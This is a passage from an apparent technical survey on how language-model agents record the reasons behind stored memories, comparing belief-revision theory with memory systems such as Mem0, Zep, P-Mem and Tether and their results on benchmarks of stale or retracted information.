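Doyle left open whether the coherence and foundations approaches could each fully reproduce the other. del Val (1994) proved in *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* that they are mathematically equivalent. Both therefore describe the same kind of rational belief change, and Gärdenfors was right that an agent can represent what matters without storing reasons as such.

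The equivalence doesn't settle which form a designer should store, because equivalent descriptions can differ enormously in size, as the short and long forms of the odd-or-even rules do. It also can't supply missing information. If an agent has saved only "the supplier is certified", it has neither a justification nor a ranking that reflects one, and no translation can recover where the sentence came from.

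There is also some doubt about whether AGM is a coherence theory. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with representing beliefs as a logically closed set, as AGM does. It attributes this to the failure of such a set to distinguish derived beliefs from the rest, and suggests that only the coherence of non-derived beliefs matters for justification. On that view, even a coherentist agent would have to mark which beliefs it had derived.

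### Pollock's objection to starting from postulates

In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies argued that a theory of belief revision must also take into account the arguments behind an agent's beliefs, because new information can defeat an argument without contradicting its conclusion. They criticized AGM theorists for starting from general principles and looking only at the beliefs and the logical relations between them.

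Suppose an object looks red, so you believe it is red. You then learn that it is under red lights. How it looks is no longer a good reason to believe it is red, but the lighting is no reason to think it is some other colour, because red things look red in red light too. Pollock and Gillies call such information an *undercutting defeater*, as opposed to a *rebutting defeater*, which is a reason to think the conclusion false.

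A retraction notice is usually an undercutting defeater. Under AGM's postulates for revision, an agent that receives new information consistent with everything it believes adds that information and gives up nothing. If the purchasing agent has never formed a view on whether the article is reliable, the notice contradicts none of its beliefs, so the agent must keep b1.

The AGM theorist can reply that the agent should have stored "the article is reliable" as a belief, so that the notice would contradict it. That works, but only by putting part of the argument for b1 into the belief set, and it still doesn't record how strong the argument is. Two agents might both believe that delivery takes ten days, one because of a signed contract and the other because of a rumour. An email saying twenty days should affect them differently.

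Pollock and Gillies would have an agent store the whole network of arguments, including the defeated ones, and give up a belief by removing the arguments for it. But this alternative starts from a theory of reasons, and some of the disagreement moves into that theory. In OSCAR, the program that implements Pollock's theory, an argument is as strong as its weakest link, and a belief with several arguments is only as strong as the best of them. By that rule, a second independent audit as good as the first would add nothing to the agent's confidence in b3, which many people would dispute.

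### When the believer is a program

Harman's worry about storage hardly applies to a computer. The network of 120,000 entries considered earlier would take up less than a megabyte at eight bytes an entry. But reasons can clutter a language model's limited context window. If every belief came with its sources and their sources, a plan based on twenty facts with two sources each would bring in at least sixty other records. The agent can avoid this by storing the reasons where the model doesn't normally see them. The TMS reads them and passes on only the beliefs that are in, and the model looks at the reasons when it has to settle a conflict or explain a decision.

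The psychological objection is even weaker, because designers can make a program store the reasons that people forget. Researchers have since tested whether language models also keep conclusions that have been withdrawn. Entrenchment is still useful for choosing between conflicting sources, but not as a replacement for reasons.

Gärdenfors's objection about the effort of keeping reasons also applies to recording them correctly. An audit log can't replace a justification, because it lists every record the model read before it wrote b3, including any that b3 doesn't rely on. Suppose the model read twenty records and needed only three, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing within a year. The chance that b3 loses a record it needs is about 3%. If the agent treats all twenty as necessary, the chance that it withdraws b3 rises to about 18%, and most of those withdrawals will be mistakes.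 An accurate justification would list only the three necessary records, and identifying them probably means extra work for the model each time it saves a conclusion.

Whether keeping reasons is worth the work depends on how often sources fail and how much harm a stale conclusion can do. Gärdenfors assumed that failures are rare, but even a low rate adds up in a large memory. If one source in a thousand fails each month, an agent with 5,000 sources loses five a month. If the conclusions built on those sources are mostly notes that the agent can easily check again, doing without reasons may still take less work. If the agent cancels contracts based on them, a stale conclusion can do more harm, and keeping reasons is more likely to be worthwhile.

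The agent could record reasons only for important decisions, but it would need justifications all the way back to the sources, and when it saved b3 it may not have known that a contract would later depend on it. The audit log is more useful here. Before the agent acts on the plan, the model can use the log to work out what b3 depended on, reconstructing the missing justifications only when something important depends on them. It would have to do this while the log still exists and check its answer against the records, because a plausible reason constructed afterwards may not be the one the agent actually used.

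## What do today's agent memories record about why an entry is there?

Most agent memories record when they saved an entry, and some record which message or document it came from. Very few record which other entries it depends on, so most can't identify which conclusions have lost their support when a source is retracted.

### What one record contains

One of the oldest designs comes fairly close to recording reasons. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes characters in a simulated town, each run by a language model with a "memory stream" of short sentences. Two or three times a day, the program prompts the model to draw general conclusions, called reflections, from numbered statements and to cite the ones it used. In one example, the model concludes that a character named Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, and it cites the supporting statements as "because of 1, 2, 8, 15".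 The program stores pointers from the reflection to those four records. Reflections can cite earlier reflections, so the pointers form trees with observations at the bottom.

The design doesn't use these pointers when an observation turns out to be wrong. They also don't show whether Klaus's reflection needs all four records or only one. The stream also includes plans, which the model writes from summaries of the character and of the previous day, but the paper describes no pointers for them.

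Most later systems recorded less about why an entry is there. MemGPT, which grew into the Letta framework, gives the model short blocks of text that it always sees and a larger store that it can search. The model edits a block by replacing some of its text. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) groups MemGPT with systems that manage where information is kept rather than which value is current. A-MEM stores notes with keywords, tags, a short description and links to related notes. When a new note arrives, the model chooses which of the most similar existing notes to link it to, and may rewrite their tags and descriptions. These links don't record whether one note was derived from another.

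Mem0, a widely used commercial memory service, changed its design in April 2026. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier version, which compared each new fact with the ten most similar stored ones. A model then chose whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete one the new fact contradicted, or do nothing. A new fact could therefore change only entries that resembled it. Mem0's *The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* explains that overwriting sometimes erased key information, and that deletion sometimes removed facts that would matter later. Mem0's migration guide, *Platform*, says that automatic writing now only adds facts, though developers can still delete them by explicit command. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, Mem0 keeps both facts and tries to rank the current one higher in searches.

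The new version of Mem0 also stores the agent's own statements, many of which it used to ignore, with the same weight as the user's. If the purchasing agent writes that the supplier can fill the March order, Mem0 can save that statement, b3, as a fact like any other. The record described in Mem0's *Memory History* includes the old and new text, the type of change, and the conversation that led to it, but has no field for the memories that b3 was based on. *Mem0*, a review of the open-source code as it stood in May 2026, found that the model may link a new memory to related ones but the default records don't identify the exact passage a memory came from.

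Of these products, Zep keeps the fullest record. Its open-source component, Graphiti, builds a graph from *episodes*, which are messages, documents or data records stored word for word. According to Graphiti's *Nodes and edges*, each fact has a list of episodes and four times: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when Graphiti recorded it, and when newer information superseded it. *How Zep tracks provenance in agent memory* (Zep, 2026) explains why one source field isn't enough. Information about a patient's penicillin allergy might come from a hospital record, a laboratory report and the patient's own remark, and a doctor would want to know which of these it came from.

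| Design | One record | Update or deletion | Links from a conclusion to its premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | A sentence, two times and an importance score | Records accumulate | Yes for reflections, none described for plans |
| MemGPT | A block of text or a stored passage | New text replaces old text in a block | None |
| A-MEM | A note with tags and links | The model may rewrite related notes | None, only links to related notes |
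| Mem0 since April 2026 | A short fact with times and categories | Automatic writes only add; explicit commands can overwrite or delete | None, only the conversation |
| Zep and Graphiti | A fact with its episodes and four times | Contradicted facts stay, marked invalid | Links to episodes, not to other facts |

### Four links that resemble a justification

In the supplier example, b3 should survive if only the article is retracted, but not if the audit is retracted too. No link that these systems commonly store is enough to produce both results.

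*Similarity links* connect entries about related things. Mem0 links memories that name the same person, company or place and uses the links to rank search results. Like similarity search, these links would lead from the article to b2 as easily as to b3, and they could fail to lead to the plan.

*Time stamps* are more useful when a fact goes out of date than when a source is retracted. *Time and Space* (2026) points out that a time stamp describes a memory, not the period for which a fact is valid. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) therefore distinguishes the time when something was true from the time when the system recorded it. With both, an agent can record that the supplier's certificate has expired and still keep the record that it was once valid. But a retraction doesn't mean that anything changed in the world, so it gives the agent no reason to put an end date on b3. The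 agent could list everything it wrote after reading the article, but most of those entries would have nothing to do with the article.

*"Replaced by" links* connect an old value to a new one. If the supplier later writes that delivery takes twenty days, the link marks the ten-day figure in b2 as replaced, but it doesn't lead to b3. A retraction supplies no new value to link to. Many designs from 2026 work this way. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists MemStrata, which replaces facts by fixed rules, and TOKI, which keeps overridden facts in audit records. It describes only one design, StateMem, as also tracking how pieces of stored information depend on each other.

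*Source citations* come closest to a justification, but they often record where a conclusion was stated rather than what it was based on. The agent inferred b3 and stated it in a message. Zep would store that message as a new episode and link b3 to it, so deleting the article would leave b3 unchanged.

Suppose instead that Zep had linked b3 to the article, the email and the audit. Zep's *Deleting Data from the Graph* says that deleting an episode removes a fact only if no other episode is associated with it. Developers who filter searches by source can choose a different rule. Zep suggests that an allergy warning should count if any of its sources is verified, but a record of a patient's consent only if all of them are. Neither rule fits b3, which needs either the audit alone or the article and email together:

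| Rule for keeping b3 | Article retracted | Article and audit retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Any source remains | Keeps b3 | Keeps b3, wrongly |
| All sources remain | Withdraws b3, wrongly | Withdraws b3 |
| At least one full justification remains | Keeps b3 | Withdraws b3 |

Some of the episodes in a fact's list may not support it. According to Zep's *Episode metadata projection*, the list includes any episode that invalidated the fact. Under these rules, a fact could remain in memory, marked as invalid, after every message that supported it was deleted, as long as the message that contradicted it remained.

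*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), similarly distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that merely influenced it. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests the complete chain of provenance.

### Do agents notice that a memory no longer holds?

A system can mark an entry as replaced only if something detects the change. STALE, Chao and colleagues' test of unannounced changes, has 400 scenarios. Each places an old remark and a later one among unrelated conversations of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact affects another, as with the cyclist's broken leg.

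Each scenario has three questions. The first is a direct question about whether the old information still holds. The second is worded as if it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as help with this week's commute. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Where there are two numbers, the first is for changes to the same fact and the second is for knock-on effects.

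| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
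| GPT-4o-mini with Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini with A-MEM | 13.5 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Most systems did worse on knock-on effects, and almost all accepted the false assumption in a question. Even Gemini, which usually identified outdated information when asked directly, mostly answered as if it were still true when the question assumed it. The models tested date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The memory products scored low partly because they were tested with GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, but Mem0, Zep and A-MEM all scored below GPT-4o-mini without a memory product.

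When new information reached LightMem, its three closest matches in memory included the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem judged only 3.3% of those entries to need an update. Search therefore wasn't the main cause of the failures. The old and new versions both stayed in memory with equal status. When a question assumed that the old information still held, LightMem answered wrongly 99% of the time, even if it had retrieved the new information.

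CUPMem, a prototype by the same researchers, makes this judgement when the new information arrives. It looks through stored entries in areas of life that the change might affect, and a language model marks each as still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. CUPMem worked very well except on ordinary requests, where it scored below Gemini.

Recording justifications wouldn't have solved STALE, because finding its conflicts takes general knowledge that no agent writes down, such as the fact that cycling to work requires two healthy legs. But suppose the agent has also ordered bicycle parts and planned a route to work. Once it notices the conflict, stored justifications would link the commute to both, whereas CUPMem has to guess which entries to check. Chao and colleagues leave cascades of several steps to future work.

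### Ledgers that keep what they replace

P-Mem (Qin and Lu, September 2026) stores a current value for each fact and never deletes the earlier ones. A new observation can support the current value, supersede it, mark it as wrong, revoke it or stand beside it as an unresolved alternative. Suppose P-Mem records a client's budget as $30,000 and then updates it to $50,000. If the client later says the second figure was a mistake, P-Mem follows the "supersedes" link back and restores $30,000.

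The test used 140 cases in which a false report gave a new location for an object, and a later message withdrew the report without repeating the original location. P-Mem restored the original location every time, while a version without the old values never did. Graphiti kept the original location in every case, marked as invalid, but never restored it because it has no operation for making an invalidated fact valid again. According to Zep's documentation, a fact also stays invalid in Zep after a user deletes the episode that invalidated it. In the supplier example, an agent using Zep would not get its ten-day delivery time back after deleting a forged email that said twenty.

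P-Mem can also record a conflict without resolving it. When two reports gave different locations for an object, with no reason to prefer either, it recorded both and flagged the conflict every time. Once a later check had resolved the conflict, it answered correctly in 97.9% of cases, compared with 57.1% for a model reading the raw reports.

These tests used simple, uniform sentences, but P-Mem did worse on natural conversation, where people often mention changes in passing. In one case, an amount changed from $350,000 to $400,000 in an aside about looking forward to owning a home, and the small model that extracted facts missed both figures. When P-Mem answered from its stored values alone, it was right 52.6% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a plain search of the original messages. A larger model extracted more, but it often stored the same fact under different names, so new values often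 didn't replace old ones.

The "supported by" links in P-Mem's ledger connect a value to the observations behind it, but not to other values from which the agent derived it. If the agent revoked b1, P-Mem would restore an earlier value or leave the entry empty, but b3 would still stay as it was. The design also allows for links from each value to the tasks that read it. These could start a cascade of withdrawals, although they would include tasks that read b1 without relying on it. None of the reported experiments used these links.

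The *Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* (2025) checks information before saving it, then sorts it into working memory, summaries, an archive or a "flagged bin" for contested content. Despite its name, its abstract doesn't mention recording which beliefs support which others, as a truth maintenance system does. Checking information before saving it might keep out an obviously false article, but it can't catch one that seemed sound when the agent read it and was retracted later.

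OpenWiki, a program that writes software documentation, does record reasons, but only the direct evidence for each claim. According to Francis (2026), in *Building Self-Correcting Memory in OpenWiki*, it stores each claim with the lines of code that support it and the version of that code. Before every update, it compares versions without using a language model and flags any claim whose evidence has changed. The agent then checks the flagged claims on each page it reads, and each stays flagged until checked. In a test that replayed a project's history, the share of outdated claims fell from 3.5% to 0.5%.

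One step may be enough for OpenWiki because its claims describe code that it can always reread. An agent could treat web pages the same way and flag b1 when the article's page changed. It would also need links from b1 to b3, and from b3 to the plan. The agent would miss a retraction notice on a different page unless it knew to look there.

### What survives a deletion

Deleting an entry often leaves its content elsewhere in memory. Ding and colleagues describe such deletion as changing what searches return rather than erasing the content. Zep warns that deleting an episode doesn't regenerate the names or summaries of entities that other episodes also mention, so these may still contain information from the deleted episode. If a patient deletes a chat about an illness, the summary of that patient could still describe the illness. In a search index, an embedding computed from that summary would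 also still reflect the deleted chat, so a search about the illness could return the summary. The cached tool results that Zhao and colleagues found surviving a correction were also copies with no link to the original.

Some systems keep old content on purpose. Mem0's history has fields for a memory's previous text and the conversation behind the change, and its event types include deletions. P-Mem marks a value as revoked but keeps it. Keeping old content is useful when a retraction proves mistaken, but it doesn't satisfy a user who wants their data erased. A truth maintenance system could partly meet both needs. It never reads a node's text, so a developer could erase the text and keep the node and its justifications, which are all that a cascade needs.

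Summaries make cascades harder to follow. Suppose the agent condenses its notes into one sentence, "Our main supplier is certified, delivers in ten days and can fill the March order", and deletes the notes. When the magazine retracts its article, the program looks up b1 and finds nothing. The claim about certification is still in the summary, but no link leads to it. Even a link to the whole sentence would be too coarse, because only one of its three claims has lost its support.

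Zep links each conversation summary to every message in the conversation, and each user summary to every episode that mentions the user. If a message proves false, these links show which summaries need review, but not which sentences to change. For a user who appears in thousands of messages, almost any retraction would flag the summary.

Keeping the original records at least allows the summary to be rewritten. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared memory designs over long periods of use and found that every design that discarded its original records after condensing them could no longer answer questions about the past. None of the language models it tested wrote dated entries for individual events without prompting. When a program created those entries automatically, answers about the past went from consistently wrong to nearly perfect.

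But the original records don't show which of them the model used for a summary. The model would have to record which ones it used when it writes the summary, as it does for reflections in *Generative Agents*.

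## How can dependencies be captured from ordinary conversation?

A classical truth maintenance system receives a justification from the reasoner with each conclusion. PACMI and MEMOREPAIR also start from links that somebody has already supplied. In ordinary conversation, a language model has to extract these links, because an agent's reasons are scattered through chats, logs and documents. For example, a pasted build log might mention that a library uses a certain model, and the news that undermines the library might arrive weeks later in a message about something else. The language model can extract the links when the agent reaches a conclusion, or it can wait until something changes and then look for conclusions that no longer hold.

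### Writing the link along with the verdict

Wang and colleagues also propose a remedy, Tether, in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, the paper about the assistant that published a library despite a revoked signing key. Tether adds one field to an ordinary memory of separate facts.

Tether stores two kinds of record. A fact record holds one statement from the conversation, such as which key signs a service. A check record holds a verification tool's verdict on one exact version of an object. Its value is true for a pass, false for a failure, and null if no verdict stands. Each check record also has the new field, `derived_from`, which lists the exact versions the verdict depends on. The library's record lists the model it uses, and the model's record lists the key.

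After each session, a language model called the writer receives the transcript and about ten related records from memory, then decides what to add, change or remove. One extra paragraph in its instructions explains the new field. The writer must take dependencies from what the session or the retrieved records state, and it must never record a pass that the tool did not return.

Tether uses the links when the agent reads its memory:

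1. It treats a version as suspect if that version's own verdict is false or null, or if any record mentions a higher version of the same object.
2. It follows the links through the whole store and finds every passing verdict that rests on a suspect version, directly or through several steps.
3. It runs the usual search, but shows those verdicts to the agent as null.

The agent receives a null verdict without the links or the reason for it. The null means only that the agent has no verdict to rely on and should check again. It resembles the "out" label in a justification-based TMS, which also means unsupported rather than false.

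### Why a better reader is not enough

Wang and colleagues' *locality observation* is that if a search returns the same records whether or not something upstream has failed, and none of those records concerns the failed object, no reader can be right in both cases without repeating the check. Something outside the search results therefore has to change what the reader sees. A program could add the missing records or, as Tether does, change the verdict. Either approach requires knowing what the library depends on, which is easiest to record when the agent first verifies the library, while the build log is still in view.

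### What FALLOUT measured

To test this, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, which generates long histories of simulated work with software, research data or manufactured parts. Each object has numbered versions, and a version passes only if its own check stands and everything it rests on passes:

pass(*v*) = own(*v*) ∧ pass(*u*<sub>1</sub>) ∧ … ∧ pass(*u<sub>n</sub>*)

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u<sub>n</sub>* are the versions that *v* depends on. A language model plays the user without knowing what the experiment is about. It pastes in documents that state the relations and, at least five sessions later, passes on a notice that names only the failed object. In some cases the agent gets no notice and discovers the failure through its own check. An agent without memory works through each history once, so every memory system can be built from the same conversations.

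The user then asks the agent to publish three to five objects. The agent can check any of them, but each check has a cost, and the tool reports only whether the object passes. The agent's instructions are to reuse what its memory establishes and check the rest. The main test had 60 simulated worlds, 720 requests and 2,903 objects, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna in every role. Of those objects, 1,364 were *downstream* failures, meaning they failed because of something they depended on.

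| Memory | Downstream failures published | Checks per object | Checks per unaffected object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, check everything | 0% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Plain facts | 61.9% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Plain facts, discarding all earlier verdicts after a failure | 0.3% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.15 |

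With plain facts, the agent published 55% of the failing objects one link from the failure and 71% of those three or more links away. The locality observation fits the cases where the agent saw an outdated pass, decided without checking, and had no record of the failed object in view. In those cases it published 645 of 657 objects. But it also published 199 of 318 when a record of the failed object was in view, so finding the right record was only part of the problem. Even when the writer and the reader both saw the entire store, which made the memory text eight times as long, the agent published 25% of the downstream failures.

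Having a program follow the links instead of the model also helped. When the researchers showed the agent the records behind each verdict but withdrew nothing, it published 2.6% of the downstream failures and read 55% more text.

A-Mem and Graphiti were safe mostly because the agent was reluctant to rely on them. In a smaller test, the agent was instructed to publish anything that memory showed as passing, without checking it first. It published 37% of the downstream failures with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, compared with 12% with Tether. Graphiti marks a fact as invalid when a newer one contradicts it, but a revoked key doesn't contradict the statement that a library passed. Graphiti also invalidated only 90 of the 184 facts stating that the failed objects themselves had passed.

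Discarding every earlier verdict after a failure was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks, because the agent had to re-check almost everything that was still sound. The difference would probably be larger in a real deployment, because FALLOUT's failures come late and close together, whereas an agent that met a new failure every week would have to discard its verdicts each time. A narrower rule, which discarded only the verdicts on objects that shared a fact with the failed one, worked for failures one link away but missed 46% to 57% of those further away.

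Tether made 37% fewer checks than checking everything would have. Writing the links used 21% more tokens than writing plain facts, and following them took less than a tenth of a millisecond per request. The researchers estimate that Tether's savings exceed its overhead once a check takes the equivalent of more than about 5,400 tokens, as a laboratory test or site audit certainly would.

Tether withdraws a verdict whenever something the verdict depends on has a newer version, even if the old version is still sound. This rule wrongly withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that should have stood. Checking a verdict again doesn't fix this, because the newer version stays on record and Tether withdraws the verdict again at the next read.

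The researchers also stored the nulls permanently to avoid recalculating them. The agent then published 2.0% of the downstream failures. In later sessions, the writer read the nulls as if someone had stated them, and more often left failed objects marked as passing. A memory should therefore keep the labels it calculates separate from the statements it was given.

Another test used 24 real security advisories for software written in Go, with real libraries and invented services built on them. The libraries' files list their dependencies, and Tether's writer recorded 332 of the 334 relevant links. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a re-check, the agent published 62% of the downstream failures with a memory of plain facts and none with Tether. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, the writer often failed to identify which versions it covered. The agent then published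 about two thirds of the directly affected versions with either memory, because links don't help when the writer hasn't recorded the failure.

### When the relation and the verdict arrive separately

In the main test, the user stated each relation in the same message that asked for the check. Real conversations are less orderly, so in a 20-world version called FALLOUT-Split, the relations sometimes appeared in their own session.

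| When the user stated the relations | Links Tether recorded | Downstream failures published |
|---|---|---|
| With the request to verify | 100% | 0.6% |
| One verification session earlier | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| Two verification sessions later | 65.8% | 22.1% |

Tether was still much safer than plain facts, where the agent published around 60% in all three conditions. But it was less safe than A-Mem and Graphiti, where the rate stayed at about 2% to 3% because the agent checked nearly everything. The 22.1% comes from only a few of the simulated worlds, so the true rate could be well above or below it.

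Missing links explain almost all of the increase. The agent published 40 of 81 failing objects when a link was missing, but only 1 of 370 when Tether had recorded the complete chain. When a relation came early, the writer had to retrieve it to record the link. It recorded all 274 links whose relation it retrieved and none of the 52 whose relation it missed. When a relation came late, the writer had to edit a stored verdict, and it did so for only 162 of 236 links, even with the verdict in view. Its instructions were to update a verdict when a session changed whether that verdict stood, which a newly stated relation doesn't do.

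Part of this problem looks fixable. Wang and colleagues suggest attaching links to the relations instead of the verdicts, so the writer would not have to find and edit an old record. When they replaced Tether's links with the true ones, the overall rate in FALLOUT-Split fell from 9.1% to 0.2%.

Results also depend on which model is the writer. In the main test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recorded 99.5% of the links, and the agent published 0.6% of the downstream failures. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recorded 93% of the links but missed 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, and the agent published 30% of the downstream failures.

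### The arithmetic of missed links

The supplier example shows how the chance of a missing link grows with the length of the chain. Suppose the audit is already gone and the magazine retracts its article. The retraction reaches the plan to cancel the backup supplier through three links: from the article to b1 (the supplier is certified), from b1 to b3 (it can fill the March order), and from b3 to the plan. If the writer records each link with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it records all three with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, and the plan wrongly stays in place in roughly one case in seven.

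| Links in the chain | Intact if the writer catches 95% | Intact if it catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |

To keep 95% of three-link chains intact, the writer would have to catch 98.3% of the links.

Wang and colleagues tested this by deleting Tether's links at random. With 5%, 10% and 20% of the links gone, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of the downstream failures. A broken chain doesn't always cause a mistake, because the agent sometimes checks anyway. The results were close to the plain memory's failure rate multiplied by 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*d*</sup>, where *p* is the share of links deleted and *d* is the number of links to the failure. With three links and 5% deleted, the formula gives 71% of 14%, or about 10%.

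Real omissions are unlikely to be independent. A writer that overlooks a document loses every link in it, so some chains lose several links and others lose none. A second route also helps, because if a conclusion needs two premises that both rest on the same article, a retraction needs to pass through only one of them to reach the conclusion. With two separate routes of two links each, at least one route is intact 99% of the time.

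### Confirming evidence that makes a belief easier to lose

*Grounded Continuation* records dependencies turn by turn. A language model, the Interpreter, classifies each remark as one or more of eight operations, such as reporting an observation, proposing a hypothesis, supporting or undermining one, or revising an earlier claim. A program then updates a map of which claims depend on which. In a scripted example, three engineers first suspect that an overloaded data store is causing login failures, then notice that the error code doesn't fit, and eventually realise that the login failures are overloading the data store. The map keeps the abandoned hypothesis along with the evidence against it.

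Following the links was the easy part. Given the correct links, the program found exactly the right dependent steps in all 64 scenarios from investigation files, while a search that followed links for only one step did so in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain, and 61 when given the whole file of 51,000 tokens.

Building the map from raw text is harder to judge. On one benchmark, GPT-4o as Interpreter registered 4,355 of the 4,361 edits that removed a premise the conclusion depended on. This mainly shows that the model can tell when one statement removes or replaces another, which is simpler than working out why a speaker believes something. In the engineers' conversation, the best Interpreter identified exactly the right operations in 63% of the turns. On 20 long open-ended conversations, the method averaged 0.249 on questions where someone had revised a premise,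 compared with 0.202 for ordinary search. It made no significant difference on questions where every premise still stood.

The map has a flaw that also affects Tether. New evidence for a claim makes the claim easier to lose, because each claim has a single list of supports and all of them must hold. Suppose b3 rests on b1 and b2, and the site audit then confirms it. The Interpreter adds the audit to b3's list. Losing the audit is then enough to put b3 in doubt, even if the article and the email are both sound.

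In both systems this creates extra work but doesn't leave a false conclusion in use, because *Grounded Continuation* only reports the affected claims for review and Tether's null prompts another check. That is acceptable when the check is an automatic scan, but checking b3 again could mean another site visit. The writer could avoid the problem by deciding, each time it adds a support, whether the conclusion needs this evidence or the evidence is enough by itself. These decisions would give it the separate in-lists of a justification-based TMS. Neither paper tests how well language models make that distinction.

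### Looking for broken conclusions afterwards

Some dependencies are never stated in a conversation, so a memory writer that copies only stated relations would miss them. In STALE, for example, cycling to work depends on having a healthy leg. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such dependencies when an agent rejoins a team that has carried on without it.

TRACE first applies explicit replacements and cancellations. A language model then looks for later events that might undermine an older memory, and this search deliberately includes doubtful cases. A second call checks whether each proposed event really rules out using the older memory now. In the paper's travel example, an agent returns with a note about an eight o'clock pickup from the Sunrise Hotel. The team has since moved the booking to another hotel, and the train now leaves half an hour later. The hotel change invalidates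 the pickup note, but the later train alone would not, because an early pickup would still get the family to the station.

The second stage rejects most of what the first proposes. On 200 cases from STALE involving knock-on effects, the scan with a Qwen model suggested 5,610 pairs, and the verifier accepted 385 (6.9%). If the verifier was mostly right, withdrawing every memory that looked related would have discarded much sound information.

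TRACE answered 52.3% of the questions correctly on those cases, against 30.0% for the best simpler policy tested. Without the search for unstated invalidations, its score fell to 26.5%. It beat the best simpler policy by 18.5 percentage points with a Gemini model and by 27.5 with a DeepSeek model.

Finding dependencies this way takes a lot of computation. On a subset of 60 cases, TRACE scored 58.9% and used about 500,000 tokens per case, more than twice as many as the simpler policies. CUPMem, which searches for affected memories each time new information arrives, scored 80.6% but used almost two million tokens per case.

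The work of checking old memories against later events can grow with the number of memories multiplied by the number of events, so a thousand of each gives a million possible pairs. TRACE's score on the subset fell from 73.3% when the agent left in the first five sessions to 43.3% when it left in the eleventh to fifteenth, while its token use doubled. Having more old memories to check is a likelier explanation for the decline than longer absences, the explanation Xiong and colleagues give. Every agent returned after session 50, so those that left later were away for less time.

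The verifier can also miss an obvious change. One user at first liked familiar places and predictable outings, but later described wandering through unfamiliar neighbourhoods without a plan. When asked whether the user should join a six-hour tour with a rigid schedule, the agent had both descriptions but relied on the old preference, because TRACE had never confirmed that the second overrode the first.

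Comparing memories in pairs would probably also miss long chains. The revoked key and the library's passing verdict look unrelated unless something connects them through the model. Stored links handle long chains well, so the agent could use both methods. Once the verifier confirms that the pickup depends on the hotel, the agent could save that dependency as a link and skip the scan the next time the hotel changes.

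### What influenced a conclusion and what supports it

Tether copies relations that people have stated, but the agent inferred b3 itself. Nobody stated in any document that a certified supplier with ten-day delivery can fill the March order. To record a justification for b3, the agent has to identify what its own reasoning relied on.

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, explains that dependencies are hard to capture because anyone can judge whether a record *supports* a conclusion by reading both, but not whether it *influenced* the conclusion. Influence depends on what would have happened without the record, so establishing it usually takes an experiment, such as removing the record and running the model again. The survey also grades links by their origin. The software running the agent can log which records the model read, and a person or another model can infer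 links afterwards. The weakest links are those the agent declares itself, such as citations, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. Its written reasoning is unreliable for the same reason, since the model generates that text too and it doesn't record the computation that produced the answer.

Suppose the agent reads b1, b2 and an enthusiastic forum post about the supplier, concludes b3, and cites only b1 and b2. When a developer removes the post and runs the model again, it no longer reaches b3. If the post later proves to be fake, a TMS would keep b3 because the cited justification doesn't include the post. That is correct if the certificate and the delivery time are enough to establish b3. But the second run suggests that they were not enough for the model to reach b3, which is a good reason to re-examine it.

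Linking b3 to everything the model read would include the post, but it would also cause far too many withdrawals. In the earlier example, the model read twenty records and needed only three. This problem gets much worse when conclusions build on one another. If a plan rests on twenty conclusions and each of those rests on twenty sources, the plan depends on 400 sources. If each source has a 1% chance of failing within a year, there is a 98% chance that the agent would have to withdraw the plan. If each step lists only the three records it needs, the plan depends on nine sources and the chance falls to about 9%.

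A moderate number of unnecessary links does less harm. When Wang and colleagues added false links to Tether's store, equal to 20% of the existing links, the agent did not publish more failing objects, but it checked unaffected objects twice as often (0.30 times each instead of 0.15). An agent that can check objects easily can therefore record doubtful links, while one that has to send auditors to a factory needs to be more selective.

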